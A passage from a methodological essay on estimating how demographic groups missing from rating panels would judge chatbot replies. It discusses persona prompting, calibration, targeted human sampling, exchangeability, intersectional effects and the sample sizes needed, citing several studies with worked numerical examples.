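The estimate for a group with no raters depends entirely on the prediction, so persona ratings need to be accurate for the kinds of people that panels miss. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 openly available language models with 971 people who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. None of the texts were chatbot replies. For each text, they measured how closely a model's spread of answers on a five-point scale matched that of a demographic group, first without naming the group in the prompt and then naming it.

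When no group was named, the models' answers were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Naming the group helped 10 of the 11 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Of the 12 models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots and AI judges usually are, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

The average also hides differences between groups. For offensive comments, telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person moved its answers further from those of Black raters, by the equivalent of shifting about 30% of the answers one more step in the wrong direction. The effect was larger for Black women. Naming a minority group did not make the model's answers on politeness worse in this way.

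Occhipinti and colleagues then compared how much each group's actual average rating differed from the overall average with how much the persona changed the models' ratings. The table shows some results for instruction-tuned models, as percentages of the scale's length.

| Group | Task | Real difference | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Offensiveness | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Women | Offensiveness | +0.3 | +3.9 |
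| White | Offensiveness | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Asian | Politeness | −2.7 | +2.9 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone did, but the models behaved as if women were more easily offended. For Asian raters' judgments of politeness, the change was in the wrong direction.

Even when naming a group improves a model's ratings, the improvement can have little to do with that group. The models initially rated the emails as much less polite than people did. Naming almost any group raised the models' ratings closer to the human ones, but only 5 of 11 personas moved them in the direction in which the group actually differed from other people. Real ratings from any group would have shown that the models' ratings were too low overall, but only ratings from the group itself, or from people very like them, can reveal the errors specific to that group.

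*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence of the same kind. The study compared four small models, without personas, with people from many regions. It ranked people by how closely each person's pattern of disagreement with a model resembled the model's own pattern when it disagreed with everyone. When the model's pattern was built from three other datasets, about 22% of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the closest quarter, compared with 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The young African men were the largest group of raters, so a shortage of data about them does not explain the gap. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' training text underrepresents African views. However, the figures were almost identical for all four models, which could also mean that the measure hardly depends on the model.

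### What a few real answers add

Some of a language model's errors are common to all groups, and an evaluator can correct these easily. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did so in *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting* with a simple regression from predicted shares to real ones. Suppose that when a model predicts that 90% of people will choose an answer, 70% do on average, and when it predicts 10%, 30% do. The regression then halves each prediction and adds 25 points, so a prediction of 80% becomes 65%. The corrected shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

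They tested this calibration on 92 opinion survey questions, using 15 language models. It improved the match with real answers in about 95% of settings, and by 16.3% on average. Five examples were often enough to come close to the best result. However, each example was the full distribution of one group's answers to one question, which takes far more than five people to measure.

When the five strongest models were asked to state the percentages directly, calibration raised their average similarity score from 80.1 to 85.1 out of 100. Also naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 86.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting general errors, not from telling groups apart.

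When prompts did not name a group, calibration raised the average score across the five models from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa but lowered it from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. Each model gave the same prediction for all regions, before and after calibration, because the same regression was used for every group. Calibration moved that shared prediction closer to some regions and further from others.

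On the World Values Survey, three quite different models had exactly the same scores for high-, middle- and low-income people after calibration. Most likely, the regression gave the models' outputs no weight and predicted an equal share for every answer. An evaluator should therefore compare a calibrated model with a baseline that uses no language model. Kambhatla and colleagues also tested on the same groups that supplied the training examples, so their gains don't show how well calibration works for a group with no human answers to train on.

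Another way to use a few real answers is to put them in the prompt as examples. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tried this in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, with eight models that rated the offensiveness of comments and the politeness of emails. On each task, examples worked at least as well as the other prompts for seven of the eight models. Claude Haiku 4.5's average error on offensiveness was 28.9 percentage points with a plain prompt, 48.4 with personas and 5.3 with examples. GPT-5.2 improved much less, and with examples it was still off by 24.5 points for people aged 50 and over.

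### Directing human ratings to the hardest groups

If a language model is much worse for some groups than for others, the evaluator can spend more of the budget for human ratings on those groups. Mehrotra and colleagues call their version of this Perspective-Driven Inference:

1. Collect a first batch of human ratings at random.
2. Train a model to predict the language model's squared error from a rater's demographics.
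3. Choose further raters with a probability proportional to that predicted error, keeping some chance of selection for everyone.
4. Update the error predictions after each batch.
5. Estimate each group's average from the language model's ratings, corrected with the human ones. Each human rating is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection.

A person whose predicted squared error is three times as large as another's is three times as likely to be chosen, and their rating then counts a third as much. The extra sampling makes the estimate for their group more precise without giving its members too much influence.

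The test used 1,000 existing human ratings for each task and gave the method only 200 of them. The table shows the average error for GPT-5.2 on offensiveness, in percentage points. The last two columns show results from combining GPT-5.2's ratings with 200 human ratings.

| Age of raters | Personas only | Human ratings chosen at random | Human ratings directed by predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
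| 18 to 34 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 35 to 49 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 50 and over | 28.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Adding human ratings helped every group, but directing them helped only the oldest, by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance in 20 trials. The error for the youngest group tripled, though it received almost as many ratings as before (85 instead of 87), so the uneven weights are a more likely cause than the lost ratings. On politeness, the oldest group's error fell more, from 13.6 points to 11.2, with an average of 12 ratings instead of 9, but the average error across all three groups still rose slightly.

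Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to improve estimates for the hardest groups, not for everyone. It also requires the language model's errors to differ between groups. They found no clear differences in two other datasets, on irony and hate speech, and did not run the method on them. They recommend checking for these differences in the first batch before deciding how to choose the rest.

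The first batch can miss a small group. In the tests it had 100 ratings, so a group that supplies 1% of the available ratings has a 37% chance of not appearing in it. The error model then has to extrapolate the language model's error for that group from other groups. Later batches can correct this estimate if the group's members are available to rate. An evaluator who already knows which group matters can recruit its members directly instead.

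## Where group biases cannot be learned from the other groups

The six-country panel predicted an acceptance rate of 70% for a seventh country, and its held-out errors averaged 2.4 points. If a careful survey then found that only 50% of adults there accept the replies, the prediction would be 20 points too high, which is more than eight times the average held-out error and four times the largest.

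Nothing in the test could have warned the evaluator. Imagine two worlds in which the same people from countries A to F join the panel and give the same ratings. In one world the seventh country's rate is 70%, and in the other it is 50%. The evaluator has identical data in both, so every held-out error is the same and any method makes the same prediction. If $m$ is that prediction,

$$|m - 70| + |m - 50| \geq 20$$

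so the method must be at least 10 points off in one of the two worlds. More raters in the six countries would not change this, and neither would a better model. Only an assumption about how the seventh country relates to the others can favour one world over the other.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial excludes some patients. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) discusses HIV trials that admit only people whose count of CD4 cells, a kind of immune cell, is above or below a set level. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment's effect varied with the count among the people admitted, they would not know the effect beyond the cut-off. It might keep rising, level off or reverse, and the trial's data would fit all three.

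The assumption of exchangeability favours the first world. Under the normal model used earlier, a gap of 20 points or more has a probability of about 0.1%, but only for a country drawn from the same distribution as the other six. The problem becomes visible once the panel includes the seventh country. Hiding each of the seven in turn then gives an average error of 6.1 points, with an error of 20 for the seventh.

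### Groups are usually missing for a reason

Groups are more often missing from a panel because of language, internet access, cost or an entry rule than by chance. These causes can also affect ratings, which makes exchangeability harder to believe. A survey company may have no panel in a country because few people there are online. If there is also little online text in the country's main language, a chatbot trained on online text will probably write worse replies in that language. Ratings from that country would then be low for much the same reason that they are missing.

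An evaluator can look for this problem among the groups that were hardest to recruit. If acceptance falls steadily from the countries with the most internet access to those with the least, it is probably lower still in a missing country with even less access. Finding no trend is weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because even the hardest-to-reach raters in the panel did join.

It also helps to state how much of the target population the panel could have reached. In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) divide a population into people the study represents well, people who had only a small chance of taking part, and people with no counterpart in the study. They keep the last group separate because the study's data cannot identify the treatment's effect on it. If an AI panel requires English, the evaluator would report what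 share of the chatbot's users cannot read English and give no panel-based estimate for them.

A test with AI-generated images gives some idea of what a panel loses when it lacks an ethnic group. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate the harmfulness of images made from 1,000 prompts. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, to find images that the group would probably call unsafe and the others safe. Among the 450 images used to test for social bias, they found 24 to 28 such cases, or about 6%, for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

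The overall differences between groups were small. If one Black rater and one White rater were compared, the Black rater would give the higher harm score 57% of the time. A panel without Black raters could therefore get the average score nearly right and still miss particular images that many Black people would find harmful.

### Raters who resemble each other more than their own countries

A leave-one-group-out test measures the hidden group through the members who joined the panel. Suppose people who do paid online surveys are unusually comfortable with chatbots, and in every country they accept 10 points more of the replies than the general population. The six countries' true rates then run from 56% to 64%, while the panel measures 66% to 74%. If $\theta_g$ is the true rate in country $g$, $\hat{\theta}_g$ is what the method would predict from the other countries' true rates, and $\delta$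 is the 10-point excess, the held-out error is

$$(\hat{\theta}_g + \delta) - (\theta_g + \delta) = \hat{\theta}_g - \theta_g$$

The excess cancels, so the average error is still 2.4 points. But the prediction for a seventh country will be 10 points too high even if that country is ordinary. The small error shows only that online raters in different countries agree with each other. Weighting by age or education will not remove the excess if it is the same at every age and level of education.

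Findings about a group can also depend on which of its members took part. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, randomly split the more than 4,000 raters in D3CODE, the dataset of offensive posts from 21 countries, into two halves with similar characteristics. Both halves had judged the same posts, but only about half of the effects that stood out clearly from noise appeared in both. For example, Egyptian raters responded distinctively to abusive words in one half but not clearly in the other.

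Some of this is expected, since an effect that barely passes a statistical threshold in one half will often miss it in the other. Both halves also came from the same recruitment, so the comparison cannot measure how far online raters differ from other people in their countries.

The Twitter study that held out European regions did not have this weakness, because a region's census figure includes people who have never used Twitter, whereas ratings have no such independent figure to check against.

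An evaluator can partly check for these biases by adding questions whose national answers are known from high-quality surveys. The Pew Research Center did this when it found that online panels were still about 6 points off after weighting. Bad results are a clear warning about the panel's ratings, which may be inaccurate even when the results are good.

A more direct check is to recruit raters in one country twice, once through the usual panel and once through a random sample of addresses or phone numbers. If 70% of the panel accept the replies but only 60% of the random sample do, the evaluator has an estimate of $\delta$ for that country. Applying it to the seventh country also requires assuming that online raters there differ from the general population to the same degree.

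### Different prompts and different languages

When raters choose what to talk about, their verdicts depend partly on their questions. In HUMAINE, about 13% of conversations concerned health and 9% sport, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control task difficulty. People in a country missing from the panel might mostly ask about local law in a language the chatbot handles badly, and raters from any country would reject many of those replies.

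Groups can also agree about some content and disagree about the rest. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed safety ratings of chatbot conversations that experts had graded by severity. Its model estimated that the chance of a rater calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones among Indigenous raters, but by only 11 percentage points among White raters. The size of this difference is very uncertain because only ten raters were Indigenous. Still, a panel that judged only benign conversations would have had little chance of finding the difference.

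An uneven allocation of content can even create a spurious group effect. In a hate-speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to posts with many misspellings and slang words. They treat this result as an artifact of how the posts were allocated, because more Hindu raters happened to be given such posts and they tended to judge them not hateful.

Giving every group the same prompts prevents this confusion. For a group with no raters, the evaluator can at least examine the replies to its prompts. Suppose the developer has typical prompts from the seventh country and asks bilingual raters in the sampled countries to judge the chatbot's replies. If they accept 58% instead of the usual 70%, the replies are probably worse, and a prediction of 70% is too optimistic. The evaluator still doesn't know whether people in the seventh country are stricter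 or more lenient than the bilingual raters.

### Group effects that don't carry over to another AI model

In HUMAINE, one AI model ranked lower among older raters while another ranked higher. So if people over 55 accept 10 points fewer of one chatbot's replies than younger people do, subtracting 10 points from the younger group's acceptance rate may not predict how older people will judge the next chatbot.

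In HUMAINE's equations, the other models' ratings help to estimate how large age effects usually are, but not their direction for a new model. If nobody over 55 has rated the new model and nothing else is known about its age effects, the expected adjustment is zero, with a range that depends on $\tau$.

The effect of age also depends on the question. Petrova and colleagues report that ties on task performance rose from 32% among people under 35 to 39% among those 55 and over. On communication style, ties stayed between 17% and 20% in every age band.

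A new version of a chatbot may also differ in tone, response length or willingness to answer, any of which could change a group's verdict. The study by Petrova and colleagues compares models at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether group effects persist from one version to the next. An evaluator with ratings of several versions could test this by hiding one group's ratings of the latest version and predicting them from that group's ratings of earlier versions.

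Suppose older raters scored three earlier versions 8, 7 and 9 points below average, but scored the latest version 1 point above average. Using the earlier average gap of 8 points to predict the latest one would give an error of 9 points, while assuming no gap would give an error of 1. Unless tests have shown that gaps carry over between versions, a claim about a group should name the version its members rated.

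### Combined traits

Adding up the effects of separate traits, as HUMAINE does, can give a badly wrong prediction for an empty cell if a trait's effect differs between groups.

Suppose White men call 10% of conversations unsafe, White women 14% and East Asian men 12%. Adding the race and gender effects gives a prediction of 12 + (14 − 10), or 16%, for East Asian women. If their true rate is 5%, the prediction is 11 points too high, and it wrongly implies that East Asian women are stricter than East Asian men.

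The rates are invented, but Homan and colleagues found the same pattern. In their study, 252 raters in the United States and India judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, with between 60 and 104 raters per conversation. The researchers compared a multilevel model that added up the effects of race, gender, age and education with one that let the effect of race depend on the other traits.

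Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself for most groups. But White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same background, while East Asian women reported fewer. In the model, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe.

These estimates come from few people. The data include more than 100,000 ratings, but only 24 raters were in the "Asian" category, which was separate from South Asian, and presumably only some of them were women. In another estimate, Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as White raters to report a problem. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

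Homan and colleagues report that the model with combined effects had roughly the same predictive power as the additive one. This result is weak evidence of how well either model would predict ratings for a cell with no raters. The researchers scored predictions for one rating at a time, and each rater had judged about 400 conversations on average. Both models included a separate effect for every rater, so they could learn from a particular East Asian woman's other ratings that she was lenient. To test whether adding up the effects of each trait works for a cell with no raters, the researchers would have to withhold the ratings of all the East Asian women at once.

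Later studies also found that combinations of traits matter, though they found different combinations. Rastogi and colleagues measured how much more the members of a group agree with each other than with outsiders, using an index where 1 means no difference. Young Black raters scored 1.39, compared with 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.04 for all young raters. This makes young Black raters a distinctive group, but the index doesn't show whether the effects of age and ethnicity simply add together, since two ordinary effects in the same direction could also produce a high score. Combinations of age and gender showed no clear pattern.

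Maurer and colleagues tested combined effects directly. In the hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Neither age nor ideology had a clear effect by itself. But the important combinations varied considerably across the four datasets they analysed, so an evaluator can't copy a list of them from another study.

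One safeguard is to hide each well-filled cell in turn and predict its value by adding up the effects of its traits. If some of the predictions are far off, the range for an empty cell needs to allow for an error of that size.

### Evidence that demographics predict little

There is good evidence against worrying too much about missing groups. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets, totalling 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The raters judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of texts, or the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict individual ratings, with and without information about the rater's age, gender, race and education.

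Demographic information barely improved predictions on any of the five tasks for raters who were not in the training data. It did improve predictions for raters in the training data, but mainly for those with a unique combination of traits. The model had apparently learned to identify individuals from their demographics, without learning much about how groups rate.

Two other studies looked at whether language models agree with some groups more than others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. The group the models agreed with most also varied by dataset. But the study divided race into White and non-White, which could hide differences between, say, Black and Asian raters.

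Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, found that gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a language model gave the same label as a person. Gender and ethnicity scored 0.015 on a measure of fit similar to the share of variance explained. Adding other factors, including the difficulty of the text and the strictness of the rater, raised this to 0.213. The comparison is somewhat biased against demographics because the researchers estimated strictness from the ratings themselves, so if one ethnic group is stricter than another, the regression can attribute the difference to strictness.

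However, the models' labels matched White raters' labels better than Black raters' in all five of their datasets. In one dataset, GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.67 with White raters' average labels and at 0.42 with Black raters'. Noise probably accounts for some of the gap, since White raters made up 79% of that dataset and Black raters 13%, and averages based on fewer people are less reliable.

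These results are a strong reason not to guess an individual's rating from their demographics. They are also a reason not to fill a gap with persona ratings, because *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that language models often give demographics too much influence.

The evidence supports much less strongly the assumption that a missing group's average is close to everyone else's. As the variance shares in D3CODE showed, a trait can explain little about individuals and still separate two groups' averages. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) gives an example from people who labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. At that ratio, if 30% of White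 raters call a particular tweet sexist, about 70% of Black raters would.

The gap is much smaller for tweets on which nearly everyone agrees. Averaged over all tweets, it might be about 10 points, assuming that raters call roughly half of them sexist and that the 92% refers to the regression's scale. That would still be a large error in a group's acceptance rate.

Variance shares are especially uninformative about small groups. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the raters and its acceptance rate differs from everyone else's by $d$, belonging to it accounts for a variance of

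$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

If a group makes up 2% of the raters and its acceptance rate is 20 percentage points lower than everyone else's, the variance due to group membership is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.04, or about 0.0008. The total variance of the verdicts is about 0.21, so group membership explains less than 0.4% of it. A group with no raters contributes nothing to the calculation, however unusual its opinions are.

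The raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' data were also all in the United States. Their results may justify a fairly small $\tau$ for American groups judging similar texts, but they provide no evidence about a country nobody sampled.

### Bounds, predictors and a small sample

An evaluator who can't recruit the missing group can calculate how unusual it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the seventh country makes up 20% of the target population, the predicted rate is 70% everywhere, and the developer requires an overall rate of at least 65%. If the other countries' rates are right, the seventh country's rate $x$ has to satisfy

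$$0.8 \times 70 + 0.2\,x \geq 65$$

so the decision holds unless the seventh country's rate is below 45%. Even the 50% in the second world would be good enough, because it gives an overall rate of 66%. If the developer requires 65% in the seventh country itself, an error of just over 5 points is enough to reverse the decision.

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), a tutorial for medical researchers, recommends this kind of analysis because exchangeability between a study and its target population cannot be tested. The calculation shows how large an error would have to be to matter, but someone still has to judge whether an error that large is plausible. *An Evaluation of Bounding Approaches for Generalization* (2018) warns that sensitivity analyses often make assumptions of their own. In the example, the largest held-out error was 4.8 points, far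 below the 25-point limit, but that would be reassuring only if the seventh country were exchangeable with the other six.

Outside evidence can narrow the range of plausible values. Zivich and colleagues use a statistical model for the people a trial covered and outside evidence for those it excluded, with a range of values to reflect uncertainty about that evidence. For the seventh country, the outside evidence might be a survey about a similar chatbot.

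Group-level predictors work best when they measure the likely reason for a difference between groups. If the main worry is that the chatbot handles some languages badly, the evaluator could count its mistakes on test questions in each country's language, which requires no local raters. The sampled countries would have to include some of those languages, or the prediction would be an extrapolation. Even a good predictor leaves part of the differences between countries unexplained, and the two-worlds argument still applies to that part.

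#### How many raters are enough

Ratings from the missing group are the only evidence that can tell the two worlds apart, and it can take surprisingly few of them to improve on a prediction. If groups vary around a known average with standard deviation $\tau$, predicting that average for a new group has an expected squared error of $\tau^2$. The average of $n$ randomly chosen members of the group has a squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when

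$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

With $\sigma^2$ at 0.21 and $\tau$ at 0.05, the break-even size is 0.21 / 0.0025, or 84 raters. Beyond that number, the group's own ratings are more accurate on average than a prediction from the other groups.

| Typical difference between groups ($\tau$) | Break-even number of raters |
|---|---|
| 2.8 points, as in the six countries | About 260 |
| 5 points | 84 |
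| 10 points | 21 |
| 15 points | About 9 |

If the overall average comes from only six groups, its uncertainty lowers the break-even size for a $\tau$ of 5 points from 84 to 72. Ratings from fewer raters than the break-even size are still useful, because partial pooling can combine them with the prediction. With 84 raters, the combined estimate has a typical error of 3.5 points, compared with 5 for the ratings or the prediction alone.

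These numbers assume exchangeability, since $\tau$ comes from the sampled groups. If the seventh country's true rate is 50%, the prediction of 70% has a squared error of 0.04. The variance of a single verdict there is 0.25, so the break-even sample size is 0.25 / 0.04, or about six people. Seven randomly chosen adults from that country would on average give a better estimate than the six-country panel, though still a very rough one.

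The new raters also have to be typical of their group. If the recruitment method makes their average wrong by $\delta$, more raters will not remove that error. Compared with an otherwise unbiased prediction, the break-even size becomes

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2 - \delta^2}$$

With $\tau$ at 5 points, a recruitment bias of 3 points raises the break-even size from 84 to about 131. With a bias of 5 points or more, a direct sample of any size is less accurate on average than the prediction. A small random sample can therefore be more accurate than a large group of online volunteers.

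The evaluator can also use a direct sample to test the prediction. If the seventh country were exchangeable with the others and $\tau$ were 5 points, the average of 84 raters would fall within about 14 points of 70% in 95% of cases. If the country's true rate is 50%, the sample average will fall outside that range nearly nine times in ten. When it does, the evaluator should stop pooling, because a pooled estimate would still be about 60%, and instead report the sample's own average, with a margin of error of about 11 points.
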